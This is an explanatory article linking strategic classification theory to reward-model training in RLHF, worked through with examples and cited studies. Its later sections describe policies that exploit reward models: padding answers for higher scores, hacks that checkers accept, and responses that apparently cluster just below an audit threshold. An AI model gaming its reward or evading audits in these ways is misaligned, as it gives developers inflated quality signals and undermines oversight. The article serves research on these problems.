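# What strategic classification theory teaches about policies that exploit learned reward models

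## What are strategic classification and reward model training?

Strategic classification is the part of machine learning theory that studies people who change their own data to get a better decision from a classifier, a rule that sorts cases into groups such as "admit" and "reject". Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a method of training language models. Developers collect human judgments about which of two answers is better, train a second model, called the reward model, to predict those judgments, and then train the language model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. The two subjects developed separately, the first around school admissions and credit scoring and the second around chatbots. Both use a score as a substitute for a quality that is hard to measure directly, and both run into problems when the score can rise without an improvement in that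 quality.

### A published rule and the people who face it

Children from homes with many books tend to do well at school, so an admissions office that trained a classifier on past pupils would find the number of books at home a useful feature (a measured property that the classifier takes as input). But books are cheap, and Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues point out in *Strategic Classification* (2015) that parents who know the count matters can fill an attic with books that nobody reads. The number goes up, but the child is no better prepared. These parents are gaming the classifier, which means they raise the score without improving the quality it is meant to measure. They can do this without lying or breaking any rule.

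The formal version needs only a rule and a cost. The designer publishes a rule $f$ that gives +1 for acceptance and −1 for rejection. A person, whom the theory calls an agent, starts with features $x$ and can change them to $x'$ by paying a manipulation cost $c(x, x')$. What the agent gets in the end is

$$f(x') - c(x, x').$$

The agent's best response is the $x'$ that makes this difference largest. More generally, a best response is an agent's best action given the rule it faces and its costs. Not moving costs nothing, so an applicant whom the rule already accepts has no reason to move. A rejected applicant gains 2 by going from −1 to +1, so it moves only if it can get accepted at a cost below 2.

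Suppose a school admits children from homes with at least 100 books. Admission is worth 2 to each household, and each extra book costs 0.03 on the same scale. A household with 50 books gains by spending 1.5 on the missing 50. A household with 20 books would have to spend 2.4, which is more than admission is worth to it, so it buys none. The break-even point is between 33 and 34 books, so the rule in practice admits everyone who started with 34 or more. The designer's data was collected when nobody bought books to gain admission, and the link it shows between book count and school success no longer holds for the current applicants.

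The designer commits to a rule before seeing any particular applicant, and the applicant responds knowing the rule. Economists call this a Stackelberg game, in which a leader commits to a choice and a follower then makes its best response. The follower can exploit whatever the leader has fixed, but a leader who can predict the response can choose a rule that accounts for it. Hardt and colleagues, who call the designer Jury and the applicant Contestant, measure the designer's success by how often the rule's classification of the altered features matches the correct classification of the original ones.

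That yardstick assumes that changing the features never changes the person. This is true of the unread books, but not of many other responses to a rule. Podimata's 2025 survey, *Incentive-Aware Machine Learning*, contrasts a student who switches schools to get a better class ranking with one who studies more. Studying more is an example of improvement, a change that raises the quality itself, and a school would presumably want more of it. The survey also covers models in which the agent cares about the size of a continuous score and not just about passing a threshold. The agent's best response still maximizes value minus cost, but the value now depends on the size of the score.

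### From human preferences to a reward

A language model gives each possible answer $y$ to a prompt $x$ a probability $\pi(y \mid x)$. In reinforcement learning, such a rule is called a policy. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) divides reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) into three phases. Developers first fine-tune a pretrained model on examples of good answers. They then sample pairs of answers from the fine-tuned model, ask people which they prefer, and fit a reward model to those choices. Finally, they use reinforcement learning to push the policy toward answers that the reward model scores highly.

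Training a reward model can take a modest amount of human judgment. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) treats OpenAI's 2022 InstructGPT as the founding recipe for the method. InstructGPT used about 33,000 prompts to train the reward model and 31,000 for reinforcement learning. Anything the policy learned about human preferences during reinforcement learning, beyond what people had judged directly, came from the reward model's generalisation.

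A reward model is usually itself a language model with a small extra layer that turns its internal state into a single number, $r(x, y)$, for a prompt and a response. People do not supply such numbers, only choices, so the training needs a link between the two. The usual link is the Bradley-Terry model, an old statistical model of paired comparisons:

$$P(y_w \text{ preferred to } y_l \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x, y_w) - r(x, y_l)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z}}.$$

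Here $y_w$ is the answer that won the comparison, $y_l$ is the one that lost, and $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. If the scores are equal, each answer has a 50% chance of winning. A lead of one point gives the higher-scoring answer a 73% chance, and a lead of two points gives it 88%.

Training then minimises the average, over all the collected pairs, of the Bradley-Terry loss:

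$$-\log \sigma\big(r(x, y_w) - r(x, y_l)\big).$$

The loss on a pair is about 0.13 if the reward model scores the preferred answer two points above the other, and about 2.13 if it scores it two points below. Training adjusts the scores to reduce this loss. Because the loss depends only on the difference between the two scores, adding the same constant to every response's score changes nothing, and a reward of 7 has no meaning by itself.

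The pairs also don't record why people chose as they did. If labelers prefer informative answers, and informative answers in the data also tend to be long, then a reward model that scores length can fit many of the comparisons nearly as well as one that scores information. This is the same problem as in the books example, and it exists before any policy has started to respond to the reward model.

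### The KL penalty and the policy it leads to

The reinforcement learning phase could simply maximise the average reward. In practice developers add a charge for moving away from the reference policy, the model as it was before reinforcement learning began. The standard objective is

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{x \sim D,\; y \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x)}\big[r(x, y)\big] \;-\; \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot \mid x)\big).$$

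The first term is the average reward when prompts come from a dataset $D$ and responses come from the policy. In the second term, $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is the reference policy and $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures how far one set of probabilities is from another. Here it is the logarithm of the ratio between a response's probability under the policy and its probability under the reference policy, averaged over responses that the policy produces. The divergence is zero if the two policies are the same, and large if the policy often produces responses that the reference policy would almost never give.

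The number $\beta$ sets how strongly this movement is penalized, and the whole second term is the KL penalty. Rafailov and colleagues explain that the penalty keeps the policy near the kind of text on which the reward model is accurate and prevents the policy from collapsing onto a few high-scoring answers.

The objective has an exact solution, which Rafailov and colleagues take over from earlier work:

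$$\pi^{*}(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\; \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\; \exp\!\left(\frac{r(x, y)}{\beta}\right).$$

The formula multiplies the reference policy's probability for each possible response by the exponential of the reward divided by $\beta$. It then divides each result by their sum, $Z(x)$, so that the probabilities add up to one. Two responses with the same reward keep the odds relative to each other that they had under the reference policy. A response with zero probability under the reference policy keeps zero probability however high its reward.

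Nobody can compute $Z(x)$, which sums over every possible text, so developers approach the solution through repeated sampling and small updates. The formula gives where ideal training would end, but an actual run may stop well short of that point or miss it. Rafailov and colleagues used the same formula to build direct preference optimization, which fits the policy to the preference pairs without a separate reward model.

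A small example shows how much $\beta$ matters. Suppose that a prompt has only two possible responses, a concise answer with reference probability 0.9 and a padded version of it with probability 0.1, and that the reward model scores the padded version one point higher.

| $\beta$ | Probability of the padded answer after ideal training |
|---|---|
| 1 | 23% |
| 0.25 | 86% |
| 0.1 | above 99.9% |

The reader's view of the padding appears nowhere in the calculation.

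### Reward hacking and Goodhart's law

The true reward is how good a response is by the designer's standard, and the reward model only estimates it. If the padding adds nothing for the reader, the shift toward padded answers is reward hacking, because the reward model's score rises while the true reward stays the same or falls. Some researchers use the term only when the true reward falls. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) cites a formal definition of this narrower sense.

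The padded answers and the unread books are both examples of Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart. In the original wording, which Lambert quotes, a pattern in past data "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". The popular version is that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. Hardt and colleagues also start from this law in their account of classifiers.

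Lambert distinguishes exploiting a reward model from overfitting, where a model does well on its training examples and badly on new ones. A policy that has learned to pad its answers may score highly on prompts it has never seen, so it has generalised by the reward model's standard, but that standard is wrong to reward padding. Wang and colleagues explain why the problem gets worse with more training. Early on, a higher score usually does go with a better answer. Strong optimisation then moves the policy toward kinds of text that were rare in the reward model's training data, where surface features can dominate the score.

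### Which rewards developers use in 2026

For some tasks, developers no longer need a learned reward. A short program can compare the final answer to a maths problem with the known solution, and a test suite can check code. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) distinguishes these rule-based rewards from trained reward models and from language models that act as judges, but treats all three as proxies. A check on the final answer, for example, does not test whether the reasoning was sound.

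Recent training recipes tend to mix these types of reward. *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026) describes using verifiers for tasks with checkable answers and a learned reward model for the rest. *GLM-5* (2026) combines rule-based rewards with two kinds of learned rewards. *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026) describes sending each training sample to either a verifier or a reward model.

Many developers now use a generative reward model, a language model that reasons in writing about a response before scoring it. The one in *Step 3.5 Flash* compares each response with a fixed reference answer and estimates the chance that the response would be preferred. Its developers still trained it on preference pairs, with a loss much like the older Bradley-Terry loss.

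*DeepSeek-V4* (2026) departs further from the classic design by replacing reward models that output a single number with rubrics, lists of criteria for a good answer, for tasks that are hard to verify. The policy network itself judges answers against the rubrics, and reinforcement learning trains it both to judge and to answer. The developers describe the resulting scores as highly robust. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives a reason for caution about rubrics in general, because training still pushes the policy to pass the rubric as a particular judge applies it, which can differ from what the rubric's writers wanted.

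Length also remains a practical problem. *Step 3.5 Flash* includes a length penalty in its reward model's score, and *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026) adjusts rewards for length and adds a bonus for concise, good-quality answers. The stated aim in both cases is to keep responses from growing too long. Since this is partly to save compute, these measures are only indirect evidence of reward hacking.

In mathematics, developers might not lose much if they gave up learned rewards and kept only the checkable ones. *Where and What to Reward?* (2026) compared four training runs that differed in their prompts and in their source of reward. In all four runs, reasoning errors on MATH500, a set of maths problems, fell from 26.6% to between 19.6% and 21.6%.

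On open-ended requests, by contrast, the run with chat prompts and a reward model did better than the run with maths prompts and a verifier. It scored 77.0 against 62.8 on the Arena-Hard benchmark, with a correction for length and formatting. The two runs differ in prompts as well as rewards, so the gap does not isolate the reward model's contribution. Arena-Hard also uses a language model as judge, which makes its score another proxy. Still, no program can check whether advice was wise or an explanation clear, and developers continue to depend on learned judgments for that kind of work.

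Strategic classification offers about a decade of results on how to choose a scoring rule when the people being scored will respond to it. These people have their own costs and goals, while a policy is a set of probabilities that training adjusts. Which of the results still hold when a reward model replaces the classifier and a policy replaces the applicant?

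## How do you build a classifier for people who will game it?

Hardt and colleagues took the idea of choosing a rule by anticipating how people will respond to it, built a learning algorithm from it, and proved how well the algorithm performs. Most later work starts from their version of the problem.

### The game between Jury and Contestant

Besides the published rule $f$ and the manipulation cost $c$, the game has a correct classification $h(x)$, which is +1 for applicants who deserve acceptance and −1 for the rest. In the idealised version, Jury knows $c$, $h$ and the distribution $D$ from which applicants come, and publishes $f$. Contestant sees $f$ and chooses a response $\Delta(x)$ for every possible starting point $x$. The payoffs are

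$$\text{Jury: } \Pr_{x\sim D}\big[h(x) = f(\Delta(x))\big], \qquad \text{Contestant: } \mathbb{E}_{x\sim D}\big[f(\Delta(x)) - c(x,\Delta(x))\big].$$

The players are not pure opponents, since both do well when a strong applicant gets in without changing anything.

As in the books example, only rejected applicants move, and only if they can reach an accepted point for less than 2. At a cost of exactly 2, moving and staying are equally good, and in the model the applicant stays. So a rule ends up accepting everyone who can reach one of its accepted points for less than 2, including those who start at one.

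The highest accuracy Jury can reach against this response is the strategic maximum:

$$\mathrm{OPT} = \max_{f}\; \Pr_{x\sim D}\big[h(x) = f(\Delta(x))\big].$$

Jury's best achievable accuracy can be far below 100%. If every possible change cost less than 2, any rule that accepted anyone would end up accepting everyone, so Jury could only accept all applicants or none.

A real designer knows neither $h$ nor $D$. In the learning version of the game, Jury knows only the cost function and gets labelled examples of people who have not yet changed their features.

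### Moving the cut-off

Suppose an exam gives whole-number scores from 0 to 100, and the applicants who deserve a place are those who would score at least 60 without coaching. Coaching teaches only exam tricks and costs 0.1 per extra point. Acceptance is worth 2, so an applicant will pay for at most 19 extra points.

If the designer publishes the true cut-off of 60, everyone from 41 upwards gets in. The remedy is to publish a cut-off of about 80, or exactly 79 if scores are whole numbers. At 79, the applicant at 60 can get in for 1.9, while the applicant at 59 would need the full 2 and doesn't try. The table assumes one applicant at each score.

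| Published cut-off | Unqualified people who get in | Qualified people who must pay | Average cost per qualified person |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | those at 41 to 59 | none | 0 |
| 70 | those at 51 to 59 | those at 60 to 69 | 0.13 |
| 79 | none | those at 60 to 78 | 0.46 |

A cut-off of 79 classifies everyone correctly, and nobody unqualified pays for coaching. The only people who still game the rule are qualified people who could have been admitted without coaching under the true cut-off. The applicant at 60 ends up with a payoff of 1 − 1.9 = −0.9, barely better than the −1 of rejection. A cut-off above 79 would be worse because it would exclude some qualified people.

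### When one cut-off is enough

The exam has a single feature, but Hardt and colleagues showed that problems with many features reduce to the same search for a cut-off if the cost is separable, which means that it has the form

$$c(x,x') = \max\{0,\; c_2(x') - c_1(x)\}.$$

Here $c_2$ depends only on the applicant's final features and $c_1$ only on the starting features. A further condition ensures that everyone has a zero-cost option. In the household books example, both functions are the price of the books a household owns. A cost with a fixed rate per unit of each feature is also separable.

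Under such a cost function, the accepted point that costs least to reach is the same for every applicant. If its $c_2$ value is $t$, an applicant gets in exactly when $c_1(x) > t - 2$. Jury can therefore replace any rule with "accept everyone whose $c_2$ is at least $t$" and admit the same people, so the algorithm only has to find $t$. For each candidate cut-off, it works out which labelled examples would get in after gaming, and it keeps the candidate with the fewest mistakes. With $m$ examples, it needs to try at most $m+1$ candidates.

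Hardt and colleagues proved that, for any margin $\varepsilon$ and failure probability $\delta$, the resulting rule comes within $\varepsilon$ of the strategic maximum with probability at least $1-\delta$. The number of examples and the running time grow only polynomially in $1/\varepsilon$ and $\log(1/\delta)$. Their formula gives a worst-case requirement of roughly 400,000 examples to get within 10 percentage points of the maximum with 95% confidence, but far fewer may be enough in practice.

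The guarantee holds for any $h$, even one that no efficient algorithm could learn in the ordinary setting. This is because gaming blurs every distinction finer than a cut-off on cost, so nothing complicated is left to learn. The rule ranks people by the cost of reaching their features, which may not match how well those features predict quality. Where the two disagree badly, the strategic maximum is low, so coming close to it achieves little.

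Other cost functions can make the problem much harder. Hardt and colleagues considered metrics, where the cost of a change is the same in both directions and a detour never has a lower cost than the direct route. Even if Jury knows the correct label of every member of a finite population $X$, computing the strategic maximum to within $1/|X|^{\eta}$ is NP-hard for any constant $\eta > 0$. No algorithm can therefore do it efficiently in every case unless P = NP, which most computer scientists doubt.

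The proof encodes a logic puzzle in a population where every move costs either 1.5 or 2.5, which makes each move either barely worth making or not quite worth making. Such populations are contrived, and the required precision increases as the population grows. The result doesn't rule out decent approximate rules for ordinary applicants. Hardt and colleagues also extended their algorithm to cost functions that are the minimum of $k$ separable ones, with a running time exponential in $k$.

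Strategic responses can also affect how many examples are needed to learn a classifier. *Strategic PAC Learnability via Geometric Definability* (2026) proves that a class of rules can be learnable in the ordinary setting but not once people respond, even when the costs are very simple. It also lists several combinations of rules and costs for which learning still works, such as linear rules with distance-like costs.

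### Who pays for the accuracy?

The last column of the exam table is an example of what *The Social Cost of Strategic Classification* (Milli, Miller and colleagues, 2018) calls social burden. Social burden is the average, over people who deserve acceptance, of the least each would have to spend to get it, whether or not they would actually spend that much.

Milli and colleagues proved that the pattern in the table holds whenever features that indicate a better chance of being qualified are always harder to reach. Under that condition, any rule that is more accurate than a naive designer's rule when people game it also imposes a higher social burden. The Stackelberg solution, a cut-off of 79 in the exam, has the highest accuracy and the highest burden of any cut-off worth considering. They argue that designers should often settle for a lower cut-off. For instance, an aid agency after a disaster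 can't afford to help everyone who applies, but it also shouldn't make victims spend heavily to prove their need.

The burden can also fall unevenly. Suppose one group of exam applicants must pay 0.2 per point instead of 0.1. Its members will buy at most 9 points, so a cut-off of 79 rejects those who start at 60 to 69, even though they are qualified. It classifies everyone else correctly. Milli and colleagues proved that raising the cut-off widens the gap in burden between groups when one group faces proportionally higher costs. Under mild conditions on the cost, raising it also widens the gap when the qualified members of one group tend to have weaker-looking features.

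They found such a difference in features in a sample of 301,536 US credit scores, where black borrowers who repaid their loans tended to have lower scores than white borrowers who repaid. The computed gap in burden grew with the cut-off for every price per point they tried. They assumed these prices, so the data show the difference in scores but not the size of the burden.

### Putting the response inside the training loss

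Hardt and colleagues tested their algorithm on 7,076 user posts from Apontador, a Brazilian site for recommending places. Half the posts were spam, and the researchers used 15 of the 60 available features. They set the manipulation costs by hand, mostly to reflect the revenue a spammer would lose. Removing a web address or phone number had a high cost (a coefficient of −1 on the feature), as did gaining followers (1), while adding words had a low cost (0.1). The researchers computed the spammers' responses from the model and did not observe how real spammers would respond.

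They did make the test harder by computing the responses with a different cost function from the one the algorithm assumed, changing the coefficients and adding a term for the squared distance moved. Even so, they reported that their algorithm beat a standard linear classifier once there was a small amount of gaming.

Levanon and Rosenfeld (2021) reproduced this setting in *Strategic Classification Made Practical* and got worse results. A standard model classified 81% of posts correctly without gaming but only about 54% with it, where guessing gets 50%. The algorithm of Hardt and colleagues reached about 69% when the squared-distance term in the cost function was close to zero, and dropped to 50% as that term grew, because it still assumed purely linear costs.

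Levanon and Rosenfeld's own method is called strategic empirical risk minimisation. Ordinary training looks for the rule that makes the fewest mistakes on the training data. Their method looks for the rule that makes the fewest mistakes on the training data as people would alter it in response to that very rule:

$$\min_{f}\; \sum_{i=1}^{m} L\big(\Delta_f(x_i),\, y_i,\, f\big) + \lambda R(f).$$

Here $y_i$ is the correct label of example $i$, $\Delta_f(x_i)$ is the predicted response to the rule $f$, and $L$ is the loss from judging that response with $f$. The optional term $R$, with weight $\lambda$, penalises rules that are undesirable for some other reason. The rule appears twice in the loss because it determines both how people change their features and how they are classified afterwards.

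Training adjusts a rule in small steps, but even a small change in the rule can make a person's best response jump. If the exam's cut-off goes from 79 to 80, the applicant at 60 switches from buying 19 points to buying none. Levanon and Rosenfeld replace the all-or-nothing reward for acceptance with a smooth curve, so that the predicted response changes gradually as the rule changes. At each training step, a solver computes this response and its rate of change, which the training procedure uses to adjust the rule. The method needs convex costs and a rule that is linear in the features people can change, though those features can be a neural network's internal representation.

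On the spam data, this brought accuracy back to about 80% when the squared-distance cost had a weight of at least 0.2, recovering nearly all the accuracy lost to gaming. But Levanon and Rosenfeld trained their model with the true cost function, which the older algorithm could not use, so the comparison partly measures the benefit of knowing that function.

A separate test on artificial data used a wrong estimate of the cost. Training on that estimate gave 74% accuracy, and training against the worst cost in a range around it gave 91%. Knowing the true cost would have given nearly 100%. Podimata also points out that the method has no theoretical guarantees.

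The term $R$ can represent social burden. On data about credit card customers, a mild penalty on social burden reduced it with little or no loss of accuracy. This is consistent with the trade-off that Milli and colleagues proved. Near the most accurate cut-off, the people at the margin are about as likely to be qualified as not, so admitting a few more of them hardly changes accuracy. The lower cut-off also means that qualified people who must change their features to be accepted can change them less.

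### How much weight should manipulable data get?

Moving the cut-off works so well in the exam because everyone needs the same effort to gain a point. If some people are better at gaming than others, people of different quality can get the same score, and moving the cut-off won't separate them. *Improving Information from Manipulable Data* (Frankel and Kartik, 2019) works out what a designer should do in that case.

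In their model each person has a natural value $\eta$, which the designer wants to estimate, and a gaming ability $\gamma$. The designer sees only a number $x$ and publishes a rule $Y(x) = \beta x + \beta_0$, where $\beta$ is the weight on the data. People want a high $Y$, and they respond with

$$x = \eta + m\beta\gamma,$$

where $m$ measures how easy the data are to manipulate. The more weight the designer puts on $x$, the more people inflate it, and the less it reveals about $\eta$.

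Take the case where $\eta$ and $\gamma$ are uncorrelated, both have a variance of 1, and $m = 1$. If the designer chooses the best $\beta_0$ for each weight, the average squared error is

$$(1-\beta)^2 + \beta^4.$$

The first part is the error from responding too little to real differences between people, and the second comes from gaming.

| How the designer chooses the weight | $\beta$ | Average squared error |
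|---|---|---|
| Ignore the data | 0 | 1.00 |
| Fit to data from before anyone gamed | 1 | 1.00 |
| Refit to new data until the weight stops changing | 0.68 | 0.32 |
| Commit to the best weight in advance | 0.59 | 0.29 |

In this example the naive designer does no better than one who ignores the data. Refitting helps a great deal, but it settles at a weight of 0.68, which is still too high. That weight is the best one for the data as they stand, so lowering it slightly barely worsens the fit. The lower weight also reduces gaming, which immediately makes the data more informative. Frankel and Kartik proved that in their model the best weight is always positive and below any positive weight at which refitting would settle.

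The designer has to stick to this choice. With the weight at 0.59, a fresh regression on the incoming data would give 0.74, and adopting that weight would bring back the extra gaming. Frankel and Kartik suggest that a large search engine could commit to giving less weight to the parts of a web page that site owners manipulate. A single college in a crowded market probably couldn't do the same with test scores, because it would lose out to competitors that used the scores fully.

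In the table, commitment only reduces the error from 0.32 to 0.29, but it can matter far more if the people with the lowest natural values are also the best at gaming. Frankel and Kartik found that in some of these settings, refitting is hardly better than ignoring the data, while the committed rule is close to perfect. The advice can also reverse. If skill at preparing for tests helps students later on, a college may want to measure that skill too, and if it puts enough emphasis on it, the best weight is higher than the one refitting would reach.

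### What do these models assume?

All of this requires the designer to predict how people will respond, which requires knowing their costs. Rosenfeld and Rosenfeld (2023), in *One-Shot Strategic Classification Under Unknown Costs*, argue that knowing these costs removes most of the problem described by Goodhart's law, since much of the difficulty in real cases comes from not knowing how people will react.

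They proved that for linear rules, any error in the assumed relative costs of changing different features, however small, can make a rule that would be perfect under the assumed cost do no better than chance under the true one. This happens on a population they construct to exploit the error, so a typical designer should fare better. As a remedy, they train against the worst cost in a plausible range, much as Levanon and Rosenfeld did in their test with a wrong estimate, but they also prove that their procedure converges.

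The models also assume that people know the rule and respond to it perfectly. With an exam cut-off of 79, everyone who would have scored between 60 and 78 would score exactly 79 instead, leaving a gap below the cut-off and a pile-up at it. Jagadeesan, Mendler-Dünner and Hardt (2021), in *Alternative Microfoundations for Strategic Classification*, looked for such gaps and pile-ups in earlier research on real scores. US credit scores from 2003 showed no jump at 620, a common cut-off for the best loan rates, and restaurant ratings on Yelp showed no significant jump at the points where the site rounds to the next half star.

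New York's high school exams did show jumps, because teachers raised scores over the pass mark while grading. Teachers knew the rule and had full control over the score, which students and borrowers rarely have. The jumps disappeared after grading reforms in 2012.

Jagadeesan and colleagues propose a model in which each person responds to a slightly wrong version of the rule. The best cut-off is then lower than under perfect responses, and so is the social burden. If they are right about how people behave, a designer who publishes a cut-off of 79 is burdening qualified applicants to prevent a degree of gaming that mostly doesn't happen. Perfect response is still the usual starting point, and *Beyond Rational Illusion* (2026) presents it as the standard model before turning to more realistic behaviour.

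Finally, the true label stays fixed however people change their features. If coaching taught the subject as well as the tricks, an applicant who went from 45 to 60 would deserve the place, and the designer would have no reason to publish a cut-off other than 60.

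## Does a policy respond to its reward model as a strategic agent would?

Strategic classification assumes very little about an agent's motives, only that the agent ends up wherever the score minus the cost is largest. The standard training objective for a language model is also a score minus a cost, so the theory might describe the outcome of training even though a policy, unlike an applicant who games an admissions rule to get in, has no stake in its score.

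### Matching the roles

| Role | Strategic classification | Training against a reward model |
|---|---|---|
| Designer | The school that publishes the rule | The developer who trains the reward model |
| Agent | Each applicant | The policy, as the training algorithm adjusts it |
| Rule | The classifier $f$ | The reward model $r$ |
| Features | What the school can see of the applicant | The text of the response |
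| Starting point | The applicant's original features | The reference policy |
| Manipulation cost | The price of books or coaching | The KL penalty |
| Payoff | $f(x') - c(x, x')$ | Average reward minus $\beta$ times the KL divergence |
| Target | The correct label of the original applicant | The true reward of the response |

In both columns, the designer fixes a rule and the other side then optimises against it. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (Garrido-Merchán, 2026) separates exact correspondences between game theory and reinforcement learning from those that are only similar in form. It treats a best response and a greedy step of policy improvement as the same operation. But this equivalence fails once the other parties learn too, because the learner then no longer faces an ordinary reinforcement learning problem. So the mapping is most reliable when the developer freezes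 the reward model before reinforcement learning starts.

### The KL penalty as a manipulation cost

If a policy always gave the same response $y$ to a prompt, its KL divergence from the reference policy on that prompt would be $\ln(1/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y))$. The KL penalty would be about $0.01\beta$ if the response had a reference probability of 99%, and about $4.6\beta$ if it had a probability of 1%. This penalty, which is larger for responses that are rarer under the reference policy, plays the role that the price of coaching plays for a strategic agent.

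The best policy usually mixes responses. Suppose a prompt has an honest response with reference probability 99% and a gaming response with 1%, and the reward model scores the gaming response higher by $\Delta$. From the exact solution of the training objective, the odds after ideal training are

$$\frac{\pi^*(\text{gaming})}{\pi^*(\text{honest})} = \frac{0.01}{0.99}\,\exp\!\left(\frac{\Delta}{\beta}\right).$$

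The two responses become equally likely when $\exp(\Delta/\beta) = 99$, which means a reward gap of $\beta \ln 99$, or about $4.6\beta$.

| Reward gap $\Delta$ | Probability of the gaming response |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1% |
| $2\beta$ | 7% |
| $4\beta$ | 36% |
| $4.6\beta$ | 50% |
| $6\beta$ | 80% |
| $9.2\beta$ | 99% |

If $\beta$ is 0.1, the break-even gap is 0.46 points. Under the Bradley-Terry model, a lead of 0.46 means the reward model predicts that people would choose the gaming response in about 61% of comparisons. That slight predicted preference is enough to raise the gaming response from 1% of the reference policy's answers to half of all answers.

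The classical model has a hard cut-off. An applicant always changes their features if the cost of getting in is 1.9, and never does if it is 2.1. Under the KL penalty, the gaming response becomes steadily more likely as the reward gap grows, but both responses always have some probability. Lowering $\beta$ makes the change steeper and moves the break-even point towards a reward gap of zero.

The penalty also grows slowly as responses become rarer. A gaming response with a reference probability of one in a million breaks even at $13.8\beta$, only three times the figure for a response ten thousand times more common. The penalty is therefore a weak barrier if the reward model badly overrates some very rare responses.

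*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) shows that if the reward model's errors are light-tailed, meaning roughly that very large errors are exponentially rare, relaxing the KL penalty lets the optimal policy reach arbitrarily high true reward. If the errors are heavy-tailed, some policies get an arbitrarily high score from the reward model with no more true reward than the reference policy.

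The KL penalty for a response grows with the logarithm of its rarity, so going from a one-in-a-million response to a one-in-a-trillion response only doubles the penalty. If the reward model's error is heavy-tailed, the largest error can grow a thousandfold over the same range, so even a tiny probability of giving such a response raises the average score by more than the penalty. Kwa and colleagues measured the tails of existing reward models and found them consistent with light-tailed error, but they warn that future sources of reward may differ.

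### Where a policy differs from an applicant

An applicant who deserved rejection before being coached for the exam still deserves it afterwards. A policy's response has no such earlier label, because the developer wants the response itself to be good and doesn't care what the reference policy would have written instead. The policy can therefore always raise its score by giving better answers, and much of its movement away from the reference policy may be what the developer hoped for. Whether the KL penalty penalizes gaming more than improvement is a separate question.

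A policy also gets far more practice than a school applicant, who usually gets one decision. In *Rent-Seeking Language Models*, Wang, Du and colleagues (2026) trained policies for 600 steps, with 64 prompts per step and eight responses per prompt, so the reward model scored about 307,000 responses in each run. The classical theory assumes that people know the rule, but a policy in training does not need to, because it gradually learns by trial and error which kinds of text score well.

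Training can only reinforce responses that the policy produces. A gaming response with a probability of 1% appears in about 8% of groups of eight samples. A one-in-a-million response would appear about 0.3 times on average in a run of 307,000 samples, unless earlier changes to the policy had already made it more likely. The policy may therefore never produce a hack that the KL penalty would allow.

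The same limit can keep a policy from reaching good behaviour. In *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, Çağatan and Zhao (2026) trained language models of 1.5 to 14 billion parameters on text versions of small grid games. The games have a visible reward and a hidden measure of safe performance, but no learned reward model. Training raised the visible reward without improving safe performance, and sometimes made it worse. Çağatan and Zhao attribute this to the models' initial competence, which let them earn some reward from the start, so they settled into what worked before finding a safer strategy.

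Training also falls well short of a perfect response to the reward model. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) calculates the highest average reward that any policy could reach at each KL divergence and compares it with what training achieves. The common reinforcement learning algorithms PPO and GRPO stayed substantially below this limit at every divergence tested. Best-of-$n$ sampling, which draws $n$ responses from the reference policy and keeps the one with the highest score, came close to it.

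Finally, a developer chooses $\beta$, the reference policy and when training stops, whereas a school can't set the price of coaching. The developer therefore knows the costs, which were unknown in Rosenfeld and Rosenfeld's problem. But the developer doesn't know which responses the reward model overrates, and the KL penalty doesn't distinguish them from other responses. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) makes this point based on experiments with a range of $\beta$ values on a one-billion-parameter model. A higher $\beta$ kept the policy closer to its starting point, but it discouraged all movement equally.

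Keeping a policy close to its starting point can even lower its accuracy. In *Wrong the Same Way* (2026), a checker accepts both correct answers and some hacks, and a strong KL penalty keeps the two in the same proportion as in the base model's outputs. In one setting, training without the penalty had shifted that proportion away from hacks. Raising the penalty coefficient $\beta$ to 0.3 undid this shift and lowered accuracy from 97.8% to 82.1%.

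### What changes when agents respond imperfectly?

Economists call assumptions about individual behaviour "microfoundations" when they use them to derive the behaviour of a whole population. The standard assumption, that people respond perfectly to the rule, predicts pile-ups that don't appear in real scores. Jagadeesan and colleagues, who proposed that people respond to a slightly wrong version of the rule, found two further problems with the standard assumption.

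Under mild conditions, the strategic-agent model gives an optimal cut-off and a social burden at least as high as any other model does, provided that in the other model nobody spends more than acceptance is worth and nobody does worse when the cut-off falls.

The assumption that everyone responds perfectly is also fragile. If a small, random share of applicants never change their features, no cut-off is optimal for the data it produces, although such a cut-off exists when everyone responds perfectly or nobody responds. If responses are noisy, there is a cut-off that is at least locally stable, whatever share of applicants never respond.

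Jagadeesan and colleagues also cite a field experiment in Kenya, in which an app paid participants if it guessed that they had high incomes. Even when participants could see the exact weights in the app's rule, their responses varied widely, though they tended to change their behavior in the right direction. When they couldn't see the weights, they often changed it in the wrong direction.

The sudden jumps in the classical model come from its all-or-nothing decisions. A reward model gives a continuous score, and the KL penalty spreads the policy over several responses, so even a policy optimized without error changes smoothly when the reward model changes. With $\beta$ at 0.1, lowering the score of a padded answer by 0.1 divides its odds relative to an unpadded one by about 2.7. Real training also introduces errors.

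However, the pile-up might return if a developer adds a threshold. Wang, Du and colleagues added one to decide which responses to audit during training. When the reward model scored a response much higher than a second reward model did, they replaced the response's reward with one from more accurate models and subtracted a penalty if the original score was too high.

Responses just below the level of disagreement that triggered an audit were 3.7% more common than a smooth curve would predict, compared with 0.1% more common when the audits were random. The difference was not statistically significant, so this is only a hint that policies learn to stay under a threshold, as taxpayers are known to do.

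### The first measurements of overoptimisation

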